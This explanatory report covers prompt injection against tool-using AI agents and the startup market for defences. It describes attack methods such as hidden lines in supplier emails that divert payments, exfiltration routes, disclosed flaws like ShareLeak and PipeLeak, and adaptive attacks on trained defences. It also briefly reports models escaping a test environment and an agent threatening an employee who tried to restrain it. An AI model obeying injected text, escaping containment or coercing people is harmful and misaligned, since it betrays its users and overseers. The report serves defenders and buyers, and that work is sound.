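# Startups that secure AI agents against prompt injection: their products, evidence and market

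## What prompt injection is and why tools make it dangerous

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its user or operator. The usual result against a chatbot is a bad answer. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done, so a successful attack on an agent can lead to a payment, a deleted file or a leaked customer list. Since about 2023, a growing number of startups have sold products to defend against prompt injection. Some products look for malicious text, some restrict what an agent may do or reach, and some test agents by attacking them.

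Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's model GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the sentence it had to translate began with an instruction to ignore the directions above. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). (Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI that May, calling it command injection.) Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he had "no idea" how to stop it reliably. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that an attacker could do this without direct access to the system, by planting instructions in a web page or an email that a model would retrieve while working for somebody else. They compared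 letting a model process untrusted text to running a stranger's code.

### The agent loop, and where strangers' text gets in

Take an agent that handles invoices for a company. It reads supplier emails, looks up invoices in the accounts system, sends email and schedules payments. A clerk types: pay the invoices that came in this week. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that follows in OpenAI's coding agent, and the cycle in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for the Claude models, is nearly the same. For the invoice agent it runs like this:

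1. A program assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the clerk's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with certain arguments. Here it asks to read the inbox.
3. The program runs the function. The model never runs anything itself.
4. The program appends the result, in this case the text of the emails, to the prompt and queries the model again.
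5. The model produces the next tool call, say an invoice lookup and after that a payment, and the cycle repeats until it produces a message for the clerk instead.

Untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator may have written, enters at step 4. Bolin points out that each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so a sentence from the first email is normally still in the prompt when the model fills in a payment twenty calls later. The program that runs the tools receives the request but not the reason for it, so it makes the payment if the request is well formed and nothing else checks it.

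This kind of injection, planted in content that the agent reads, is called indirect. Direct injection comes in the user's own message, as in Goodside's translation example. Email is the obvious route into the invoice agent, but Greshake and colleagues list others: web pages with text invisible to human readers, code in public repositories, images, and a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

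People often confuse both forms with jailbreaking, in which a user attacks the model's safety training, for instance to get a recipe for napalm. Direct injection looks similar because a user types it, but it targets the application by overriding the developer's instructions to the model. In indirect injection, the user is usually the victim. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using one term for the other. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's test, which says that an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. The distinction matters in practice because a developer who thinks that injection means getting rude or forbidden answers out of a chatbot will dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model maker and still connect the model to a payment tool.

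### Two ways to rob the invoice agent

Suppose a supplier's email ends with a line in white type on a white background. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that generates injections against defended agents, distinguishes two things the line might achieve.

An injected line might make the agent produce a tool call that the clerk did not request. For example, the clerk asks only for payments, but the line contains an instruction to send a copy of all unpaid invoices to an outside address, and the agent sends them. The line might also put the attacker's value into a call that the clerk did request, which Ma and colleagues call parameter injection. If the line gives a new bank account for the supplier, the agent pays the correct amount for the invoice on the due date, but into the wrong account.

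The diverted payment is much harder to spot than the emailed invoices. An email full of invoices to an unknown address stands out in a log, but the diverted payment differs from a legitimate one only in its account number. The sentence that causes it doesn't have to look like a command either. Honest suppliers also write "Our bank details have changed", and fraudsters were sending that message to human clerks long before AI agents existed.

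How much an attacker can influence an agent depends partly on how specific the user's request is. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave open. "Pay invoice 4471, £8,200, to this account" fixes the action and every value. "Pay the invoices that came in this week" fixes the action but leaves the agent to find the values in the emails. "Deal with whatever is in the inbox" lets the content determine the action too, and in their tests attacks succeeded considerably more often on requests like this. But open-ended requests are the ones that save work, because specifying every detail of a payment can take about as much work as making it.

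Prompt injection can cause losses, not just embarrassment, when an agent has tools. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes injection in such an agent as a problem of authorization, in which the system must decide whether a payment should go ahead, whatever wording led to it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. He advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker controlled the agent's tools directly, which for the invoice agent would mean an attacker using the payments system.

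### One stream of text

The operator's instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's email all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the numbers into which software converts text before a model processes it. OpenAI's format labels each item with a role, which Bolin lists from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Anthropic's format puts tool results in a marked block inside a message with the user's role. These labels are also tokens, and how much they influence the model depends on its training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its label. A model can therefore mistake a line in an email for a request from the user if it is written like one.

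Computer security has met this mixture of commands and data before, and Willison took the attack's name from the best-known case. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command:

`select * from users where username = '` + input + `'`

A visitor who types a quotation mark, a semicolon and then `drop table users;` ends the name early and adds a second command that deletes the table. Programmers solved this with parameterized queries, in which the program sends the command with a question mark where the name belongs and passes the name separately. Narisetty and colleagues explain that this fixes the query's structure before the input arrives, so nothing a visitor types can become a command. The method works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell exactly where the command stops and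 the value starts.

English has no such boundary between instructions and data. "Use the account below" may be an order, a quotation from an old letter or part of a form, and a parser can't tell which. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In 2022 Willison hoped for something like a parameterized prompt, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already accepted the two separately, but injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought a parameterized prompt would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models. The underlying reason, David C explains, is that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so it has no separate operations for instructions and data.

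The invoice agent also has to interpret the supplier's email, whereas a database can store a username without interpreting it. The email contains the amount, the due date and sometimes the account, and those values are supposed to affect what the agent does next. The model therefore has to judge which influence to accept and which to refuse, and an attacker can manipulate that judgement. Better engineering inside the model would not obviously remove this difficulty. Training can improve the odds that the model judges correctly, but it does not provide the guarantee that a parameterized query gives.

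Security specialists disagree about how far to take the comparison with SQL injection. Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows (in which an attacker's data spills into memory that controls a program) and cross-site scripting (in which a visitor's input runs as code on a web page). They say that structural separation brought the older attacks under control, while attempts to recognize bad input did not. David C calls the comparison dangerous because web developers who accept it will expect an equivalent cure. Both nevertheless want the dependable protection to be in ordinary code outside the model, where a fixed check can stop an action no matter what the model has read. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

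### Who is trusted, and what the attacker can do

Most research on these attacks uses the same threat model, meaning its assumptions about whom the defender trusts and what the attacker can do. The defender trusts the user, the operator's instructions, the model and the program that runs the tools. Everything else is untrusted, including emails, web pages, files, tool results, messages from other agents and anything the agent has saved to memory. The attacker can write to at least one of these sources but cannot alter the model or the defence.

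Anyone with the invoice agent's email address meets this requirement. Ma and colleagues also let the attacker try repeatedly and see which attempts succeed. This is realistic where money is involved, because a thief will notice a payment arriving, even though they cannot count the failures. The attacker in their study does not know the user's exact request, so one planted passage has to work across many possible requests.

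Researchers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the defence. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker knows the general types of defence on the market but not which one is running. Narisetty and colleagues assume the attacker knows the whole design, including the defence, and tunes the attack against it. A vendor's test result is hard to interpret without knowing which of these attackers the product faced.

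Trust in the user is the weakest part of the model. An honest clerk may still paste in a paragraph copied from a hostile web page, a route that Greshake and colleagues had already described in 2023. Any defence that treats the user's whole message as safe therefore starts from a wrong assumption.

### The lethal trifecta

A buyer can tell whether an agent is exposed to data theft without the full threat model. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the danger to three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak data, because an attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content to fetch private data and send it out. The last capability is easy to overlook. Email tools provide it, but so does any tool that can load an image from a web address, because the address can carry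 stolen text. A tool that looks harmless alone may also complete the set when someone connects it to others.

The invoice agent has the whole trifecta even without its payment tool. That tool adds a risk the trifecta leaves out, because an attacker can divert a payment without learning any secret. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the third capability to "change state or communicate externally", where changing state means altering something in the world, such as a bank balance. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three capabilities in one session unless a human, or some other reliable check, supervises it. Willison welcomed the wider definition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but noted in an addition to the piece that the rule still allows an agent to combine untrusted content with the power to change state, which can do harm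 even with no private data in reach.

The invoice agent can give up little to satisfy the rule. It reads untrusted content in supplier emails, has access to private data in the accounts system, and exists to make payments. Meta's own example, an email assistant, can comply with the rule by reading only trusted senders, by losing access to sensitive data, or by having a person approve what it sends. The first two would leave the invoice agent with little to do. The third keeps it useful but requires a clerk to read each payment before it goes out, rather than approve it out of habit.

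Whoever runs such an agent, or sells protection for one, can work on these jobs:

1. Make the model itself harder to fool, which falls mainly to the companies that train models.
2. Choose where a security product attaches to the agent, since that decides what the product can see and block.
3. Detect injected text on its way in, or suspicious behaviour afterwards.
4. Check each tool call against fixed rules in code, for example that payments go only to accounts already on file.
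5. Cut the agent's credentials, permissions and tools down to what its current task needs.
6. Run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems its code can reach.
7. Attack the defended agent, to find out whether the other measures work.

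## Why founders and investors turned to agent security

Startups now sell products for every job on that list except training the model itself. Their pitch used to focus on what a chatbot might reveal, and now focuses on what an agent might do. In July 2024 the Zurich startup Lakera raised $20 million for software that checks what goes into and comes out of a company's AI applications. Goldman (2024), in *Lakera snags $20 million*, described the fear behind the sale as a hacker tricking a company's chatbot into revealing customer data. Matt Carbonara of Citi Ventures, one of the investors, liked Lakera's focus on prompt injection and said, "When you have new attack surfaces, you need new countermeasures." In August 2026 the Israeli company Zenity raised $125 million on the argument, as Dina (2026) put it in *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*, that guarding the model and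 the prompt misses the real danger, which is an agent acting inside a company's systems.

Founders and investors mostly give the same reasons for entering the field: companies are connecting agents to important systems, older security tools don't suit agents, and model makers don't promise a complete fix. In launch announcements, they say less about the high prices that earlier startups sold for, though investors almost certainly knew about them.

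### Agents with access to real systems

The claim about deployment is plausible but hard to measure. When Capsule Security, another Israeli startup, launched in April 2026, Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* cited a Microsoft figure that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents that employees built with little or no programming. Microsoft sells a tool for building such agents. Its figure also counts a company with one trial agent the same as a company with thousands, and doesn't show what the agents can access. Straiker, a Californian startup, relies on a forecast. Dina (2026), in *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*, reported that the research firm IDC expects more than a billion agents inside companies by 2029, about 40 times the number in 2025. That implies roughly 25 million in 2025, so most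 of the market in Straiker's pitch does not exist yet.

Several startups say their customers cannot count their own agents. One team builds a customer service agent, another automates back-office work, and purchased software comes with more agents. *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes this sprawl as the problem that NeuralTrust, a Barcelona startup, sells products to address. Neo raised $100 million in July 2026 to find what *Neo raises $100 million to hunt the zombie AI agents* (Gerut, 2026) calls zombie agents. If security teams have no inventory of their agents, surveys and forecasts that depend on their answers deserve less confidence.

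There is less evidence that customers are paying for agent security than that they are deploying agents. Rein Security, which monitors agents as they run, is one of the few companies with a reported growth figure. It said its revenue had grown eightfold since January (Orbach, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25 million Series A*), but without a starting figure, we can't tell whether that revenue is still small. Rein had 31 employees at the time.

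Some of the named customers are also investors. Citi and Dropbox used Lakera's product, and their venture arms joined its 2024 round. Customers who have tried a product are well-informed investors, but their purchases are weaker evidence of demand than purchases by companies with no stake. Resellers offer a more independent view. Alspach (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*, reported surging demand in the first half of the year. But Justin Tibbs of the reseller Presidio said the firm was still working out which young companies it could do business with, and that separating lasting products from narrow features had become a priority.

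### Security tools designed for people

A company's existing security products mostly check who is logging in, look for known malicious software, or watch for sensitive files leaving the network. Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026) explains why the investment firm DataTribe thinks login checks are inadequate for agents. An employee receives an account once, works step by step and pauses when something looks odd, and many security procedures depend on that pause. Software can create thousands of agents, which act in rapid bursts without pausing. Roughly a quarter of deployed agents can also create other agents and give them working credentials without an identity check or a record.

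A clerk who reads that a supplier has changed banks may phone the supplier before paying. When the invoice agent pays a thief without making that call, a check at login doesn't catch the problem, because the agent has a valid login and permission to make payments.

That is a fair argument for new controls, but not necessarily for new companies. The same DataTribe report found that limiting agents to the access they needed cut the rate of security incidents from more than two thirds to below 20%, the largest reduction of any control it covered. Security teams were limiting employees' access long before agents existed. DataTribe, which invests in young security companies, leaves open whether controls for agents can be built on existing identity products or need a new foundation. If they can, the companies that already sell those products have an advantage.

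### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

Capsule published flaws in two widely used agent platforms on the day it launched, 15 April 2026. In both, an outsider could type text into a form and an agent would treat it as instructions.

ShareLeak affected agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio when they processed submissions from a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared sites and documents. In Capsule's test, the agent looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to an outside address. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reported that Microsoft's safety mechanisms marked the request as suspicious, but the data still left. Data loss prevention software, meant to stop sensitive information leaving a company, did not react because the agent had sent the email through an approved Outlook action.

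That failure is better evidence against older tools than any launch-day slogan. But VentureBeat's recommended remedies included letting such agents email only addresses inside the organization. That rule would have stopped the email in Capsule's test, and a company could apply it without a product that infers an agent's intentions.

Capsule found ShareLeak on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and deployed a fix on 15 January 2026, 52 days after the discovery. A week later Microsoft published it as CVE-2026-21520, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. The entry, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists Copilot Studio as a service that runs only on Microsoft's machines, so Microsoft could fix the flaw itself. Capsule called cataloguing a prompt injection in an agent-building platform "highly unusual". Microsoft had catalogued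 an earlier prompt injection, EchoLeak, but in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant.

PipeLeak affected Agentforce, the agent platform of Salesforce, whose software holds companies' customer records. Attackers could exploit it through a public form for prospective customers that anyone could fill in without logging in. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) described how the agent could then send customer leads by email. Capsule found no limit on how many records the agent would send, and the employee who had set it to work saw no sign that this was happening. CSO, a trade publication, reported that the two flaws exposed personal information, customer and lead records, free-text business notes and data about a company's operations.

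Salesforce told SiliconANGLE that it had addressed the problem (*Capsule Security launches with $7M to secure AI agents at runtime*, 2026), but it had not issued a CVE or a public advisory for PipeLeak when VentureBeat's article appeared. Salesforce also recommended having a person approve the agent's actions. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, objected that an agent whose every operation needs approval is "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". The same difficulty arises when Meta's Rule of Two is applied to the invoice agent.

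PipeLeak also helps to explain why startups still have a market after a platform's owner patches a flaw. In September 2025, researchers at the startup Noma Security had disclosed ForcedLeak, another way to get customer data out of Agentforce. Salesforce responded by restricting which web addresses an agent could send data to. According to Capsule, PipeLeak still worked because it sent the data by email. The agent also still followed instructions in text written by strangers. A startup can therefore tell customers that another flaw of the same kind is likely, and can cite OpenAI, which has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

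### Vendors that find the flaws and sell the remedy

Capsule timed the announcement of its $7 million seed round (a company's first substantial investment) to coincide with the disclosure of the flaws. Companies that find such flaws gain customers when the flaws frighten people. When Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* noted that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its own agent security product. Zenity also has a research team, which in 2025 published an attack on a Copilot Studio agent that leaked Salesforce customer data.

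That interest can colour the description of a flaw. Capsule's launch coverage called ShareLeak critical, but Microsoft scored its severity at 7.5 out of 10, which is "high" on the standard scale; "critical" starts at 9. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports because so many are overhyped, but still describes Zenity's as sobering. Zenity had attacked a replica of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, so the experiment showed what could happen to such an agent but did not touch McKinsey's data.

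After Zenity reported the flaw, Microsoft rated it critical and fixed it within two months, according to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*. Zenity's later tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that recognized the malicious text, and its researchers doubted that it made other Copilot Studio agents safe. They may well be right, but Zenity sells an alternative to relying on Microsoft's protections, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

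A fix from Microsoft or Salesforce is good evidence that a flaw existed, because neither company gains by admitting to one, but it does not show that Capsule's product would have stopped a real attacker. The product uses small language models to judge each tool call before it runs. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that analysing intent "will sometimes work" but "cannot always work", and argued for recording what agents do. CrowdStrike sells software that does this. But the startup programme it runs with Amazon Web Services and Nvidia had picked Capsule as one of six finalists from nearly 1,000 applicants, so the disagreement is more about method than about whether the market exists.

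The research has public value despite these conflicts of interest. Every Copilot Studio customer got the ShareLeak fix, including those that will never buy from Capsule. A buyer can accept the finding and still ask for separate evidence about the product.

### Demonstrations and losses

None of the flaws described above had a known victim. In the catalogue entry for ShareLeak, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 24 January 2026. Capsule had not published its research by then, so a criminal would have had to find the flaw independently. SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that required the victim to click a link, was also a research demonstration, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*. Microsoft has fixed it.

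Demonstrations of attacks are sometimes reported as actual losses. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), an entry in the organization's AI incident monitor, classifies the two Capsule findings as realized harm and says the flaws were exploited in practice. An AI system wrote the entry, and the only evidence of exploitation it gives appears to be Capsule's own testing. CISA's assessment of ShareLeak suggests that flaw was not exploited. Estimates of how often agents lose data will therefore include some laboratory experiments if they are based on the number of entries in such a database.

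AI tools have been involved in real harm, but the cases that DataTribe and investors cite are often not prompt injection. Around 31 May 2026, someone took over an Instagram account that had belonged to the Obama White House by asking Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool for a password reset link. The attacker didn't need a hidden instruction. The software around the tool never checked whether the email address in the request belonged to the account, and a fixed check would have prevented the takeover.

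Investors seem to have been persuaded more by OpenAI's disclosure in July that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers, without any prompt injection. The venture firm Alumni Ventures wrote in *The agent did exactly what we asked. That's the problem* that the risk then became much harder to dismiss as hypothetical. *Rogue agents and shadow AI* (Bellan, 2026) reports a story told by another investor, Barmak Meftah of Ballistic Ventures, about an agent that threatened to forward an employee's embarrassing emails when the employee tried to restrain it. Neither case involved an outside attacker. Both support products that limit what any agent can do, whatever causes it to misbehave, much more than products that look for strangers' instructions in incoming text.

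Losses could be common even though few victims are publicly known. An employee would not have noticed PipeLeak, and a company that finds a supplier's payment in the wrong account may record it as ordinary invoice fraud without asking whether an agent or a clerk was deceived. Companies also have little reason to publicize such a loss. For now, a buyer cannot work out from public data how much a product is likely to save, and has to judge by what an attacker could make its own agents do.

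### Who the founders are

Many of the founders come from companies that sold the previous generation of security products. Capsule's two founders are Naor Paz, who worked at F5, which makes software for delivering and protecting applications, and Lidan Hazout, who ran research and development at SecuredTouch and Transmit Security. Paz also served in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. Dante Security raised $10 million in November 2026, and two of its three founders come from Imperva, an application security company. Orbach (2026) reported in *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents* that Moshe Lipsker had led Imperva's Israeli operations and its worldwide research and development, and that Gabi Beyo had been a development manager there. The third founder, the entrepreneur Shai Feinberg, met Lipsker in an Israeli army reconnaissance unit.

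These careers help explain why so many companies in the field, including Capsule, Dante, Rein and Zenity, are Israeli. Future founders meet in the army, learn to build and sell products at established security companies, and can use the money and reputation from selling one company to start another. Shai Morag, who leads the Tel Aviv identity company Oak, had already founded three security startups, which Mellanox, Palo Alto Networks and Tenable bought. SiliconANGLE's *Identity management startup Oak launches with $60M in funding* (2026) reported that Accel, Greylock and CRV jointly led the first round. Investors in a seed round that large are backing Morag as much as a product.

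Founders with this background know the executives who buy security software and what they expect from it. Dante's platform, for instance, shows a company what its agents are doing and links each agent's activity to the employee responsible, a kind of record security teams already know. The founders' experience helps them less with the question of whether a language model can reliably recognize a malicious instruction, which nobody had to answer when they were building application firewalls.

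People who run large security companies are investing their own money. JetStream Security raised $34 million in seed funding from backers including George Kurtz of CrowdStrike, Assaf Rappaport of Wiz and Okta co-founder Frederic Kerrest (RegTech Analyst, *Cybersecurity firm JetStream Security bags $34m seed*). Such investors know the market well, and their companies may later compete with the startup or buy it. Recent sales give founders and investors reason to hope for an acquisition. Palo Alto Networks, for example, reportedly paid $400 million for the agent security company Koi (Crunchbase, 2026).

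Unlike the Israeli and American companies, NeuralTrust presents itself to European banks and governments as a supplier that isn't American. The company is based in Barcelona and led by Joan Vendrell. The Munich investor Alstin Capital led its $20 million seed round in June 2026, Banc Sabadell took part, and the European Innovation Council and Spain's research agency contributed public money. NeuralTrust calls it the largest cybersecurity seed round that any EU company has raised, though Dina advised readers to be skeptical of that claim. A European supplier is valuable to a customer worried about foreign control, but being European doesn't make an injected instruction easier to detect, and a bank that runs its agents on an American model would still depend on an American company.

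### Funding rounds since 2024

The table lists selected funding rounds by announcement date. Series A, B and C rounds usually follow a seed round, in that order. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports that HiddenLayer, an Austin company included in the table, will spend part of its money on securing coding agents.

| Announced | Company | Amount | Round | Source |
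|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Lakera | $20 million | Brought its total to $30 million | Goldman |
| April 2026 | Capsule Security | $7 million | Seed | SiliconANGLE |
| June 2026 | NeuralTrust | $20 million | Seed | Dina |
| June 2026 | Straiker | $64 million | Series A; total $85 million | Dina |
| July 2026 | Neo | $100 million | To find unmanaged agents | Gerut |
| August 2026 | Zenity | $125 million | Series C | Dina |
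| September 2026 | HiddenLayer | $100 million | Series B | Arghire |
| October 2026 | Rein Security | $25 million | Series A; total $35 million | Orbach |
| November 2026 | Dante Security | $10 million | Seed | Orbach |

DataTribe's quarterly reports show the same shift among the youngest companies. In the second quarter of 2026, AI security accounted for nearly a quarter of cybersecurity seed deals, and all but one of the AI security companies focused on agents. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* that the share passed one third in the third quarter and that most of the companies again worked on agents. The total number of cybersecurity seed deals fell in both quarters, but only slightly in the third, so the number of AI security deals must have grown along with their share.

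These are shares of the number of deals, so a $7 million round counts as much as a $60 million one. DataTribe also puts each company in only one category, which can raise or lower a category's share. In the second quarter, it found products for agents in cloud security, application security and other categories outside AI security. In the third quarter, identity was a separate category and tied for second place, although some identity companies now sell mainly to customers who need to control agents.

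### Why the totals disagree

News stories about this market often quote totals that differ enormously, partly because trackers collect different data. DataTribe uses PitchBook's data on American companies, so it would leave out a Spanish company like NeuralTrust. Crunchbase's review of cybersecurity funding in the first quarter of 2026 included rounds of $200,000 or more. Zabelin (2026), an analyst at PitchBook, put venture investment in cybersecurity for the same quarter at $5 billion, across the fewest deals since 2018. Multiplying that $5 billion by DataTribe's one third would not give a valid estimate of investment in AI security, because DataTribe's figure is a share of American seed deals in a later quarter, while Zabelin's is the dollar value of deals at every stage.

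Definitions cause larger differences, because "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems or using AI to protect everything else, and announcements often blur the two. Cylake, co-founded by Palo Alto Networks founder Nir Zuk, raised a $45 million seed round for what Greylock's *Introducing Cylake* called AI-native cybersecurity. It serves organizations that must keep full control of their data, and protecting agents from injection is not its main purpose. Oak manages access to applications. Together Cylake and Oak raised $105 million in seed money, nearly three times the combined $37 million that Capsule, NeuralTrust and Dante raised. Whether a tracker counts Cylake and Oak could therefore greatly change the apparent size of the seed market.

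Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026) reports that ten "agentic AI security" startups had raised a total of $3.6 billion over their lifetimes as of March 2026. Less than 7% of that, about $240 million, went to Noma, WitnessAI, Runlayer and Helmet Security, the four whose main business is securing AI systems or their connections to tools. About $2.8 billion went to Cyera, which protects data, and Saviynt, which manages identities. The rest went to Torq, 7AI and Dropzone AI, which use agents to do the work of a security team, and Astelia, which looks for weak points in a company's systems.

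Software Strategies Blog separately analyzed companies that raised Series A, B or C rounds in 2024 and 2025, and put funding for AI and language model security at $414 million. Both figures draw on Crunchbase data, yet one is almost nine times the other. Adding them would count some companies twice, and the difference between them would not measure growth. It is safer to follow the market over time with one tracker that has a stable definition, or with a list of named companies that records only new rounds. Even then, the date in the table for Capsule's seed round may be well after the investors committed their money, because Capsule chose when to announce it.

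## What model makers already do against prompt injection

A company that builds an agent on a leading model gets some protection without buying a security product, so a startup has to sell something that this protection lacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to resist injected instructions, and they add checks to their own products, such as browser agents and coding tools. Anthropic's tests suggest its protection improved a great deal between late 2025 and autumn 2026.

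### Training models to rank instructions

In April 2024 OpenAI researchers published the instruction hierarchy, a way of training a model to respect the role labels in its prompt. They generated conversations in which lower-ranking text contained an instruction that either fit or conflicted with higher-ranking instructions. They trained the model to follow compatible instructions, such as a user's request for a reply in Spanish, and to answer as though conflicting ones weren't there. They also trained it to ignore all instructions in tool results, even compatible ones.

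Two academic methods, StruQ and SecAlign, come closer to the parameterized prompt that Willison hoped for in 2022. In StruQ, ordinary code puts the developer's instruction and the untrusted data into separate sections, marked with reserved tokens. The code deletes any of those tokens that appear in the data, so an attacker can't fake the start of a new section. The researchers then train the model on examples where the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign instead trains on pairs of answers, one following the developer's instruction and the other following the attacker's, and makes the model more likely to produce the first. In both methods, code separates the sections, but the model treats them differently only because of its training.

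These defences did well in their inventors' tests and much worse in later ones. Narisetty and colleagues collected the results on a scale where 1 means the attack always works. Existing attacks, with no special tuning, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that relies on the instruction hierarchy. Other researchers then attacked StruQ and SecAlign with a search that uses a model's internal calculations to find an effective string of characters. On one benchmark, attack scores rose from reported values near zero to about 1.00 against StruQ and 0.88 against SecAlign. Outsiders can run that search on any model that is free to download, but not directly on a commercial model whose internals are secret. Adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the defence, have broken other published defences too.

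OpenAI now repeats the training as it discovers new attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker for Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). It can send a draft injection to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions of an agent that reads it, and revise the draft several times before committing to an attack. Outsiders never see that reasoning, so OpenAI can learn more from a failed attack than a criminal could.

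One attack that OpenAI found this way was an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks like this one, and released one to all Atlas users in December 2025. Customers get this protection automatically, but it works best against attacks that resemble those OpenAI has already found.

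### Checks inside the products

Atlas has the user confirm certain actions, such as buying something or sending an email. It also has a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts. OpenAI recommends that mode whenever a task doesn't need a login, and advises against broad requests such as reviewing the inbox and doing whatever is needed. This advice is sensible for a person booking a restaurant, but the invoice agent can't do its job logged out, and a confirmation helps only if the clerk compares the account number with the one on file.

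Anthropic relies more on automatic checks. Its prompt injection probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode, the default in its coding agent Claude Code, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. In December 2025, Google described a related design for the agent in its Chrome browser. A second model, which doesn't see the web pages, checks each proposed action against the user's goal, and the browser asks the user before making a purchase or payment.

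Most of these checks are part of the maker's own products. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always runs the probes. A company that builds its own invoice agent on Claude gets the model's training, but may not get the probes or auto mode.

### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Model makers report their defences as an attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. That rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in late 2025, with attacks from its public competitions that had worked on several models. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to the AI news site The Decoder. This was a good result then, since rival models had rates as high as 92%.

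(Narisetty and colleagues attach these three figures to a coding test that uses another Gray Swan tool, Shade. Anthropic reported much lower rates for that test: 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200, with the model's extended thinking on and no added safeguards.)

If every attempt had the same probability of success, p, and didn't depend on the others, all n attempts would fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success would therefore be:

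1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.047, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The first prediction is close to what Gray Swan measured and the second is far too high, so the attempts were not independent with equal odds. Some test cases must be much harder than others, and an attacker who has already failed fifty times is probably working on a hard one. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%, the expected rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts are 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the measured ones. Other mixtures would fit too, but any mix of easy and hard cases makes the formula's predictions for repeated attempts too high.

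The cases that held out offer a buyer limited reassurance because they were tested against a collection of existing attacks. Someone who writes a new attack for that particular agent may have better odds. An attacker who learns from each failure can also improve later attempts, and the formula may then predict too few successes.

An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred works every time. The second is much worse when thousands of companies run the same model, because an attacker can find an email that works and send it to all of them.

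### OpenAI's statement of December 2025

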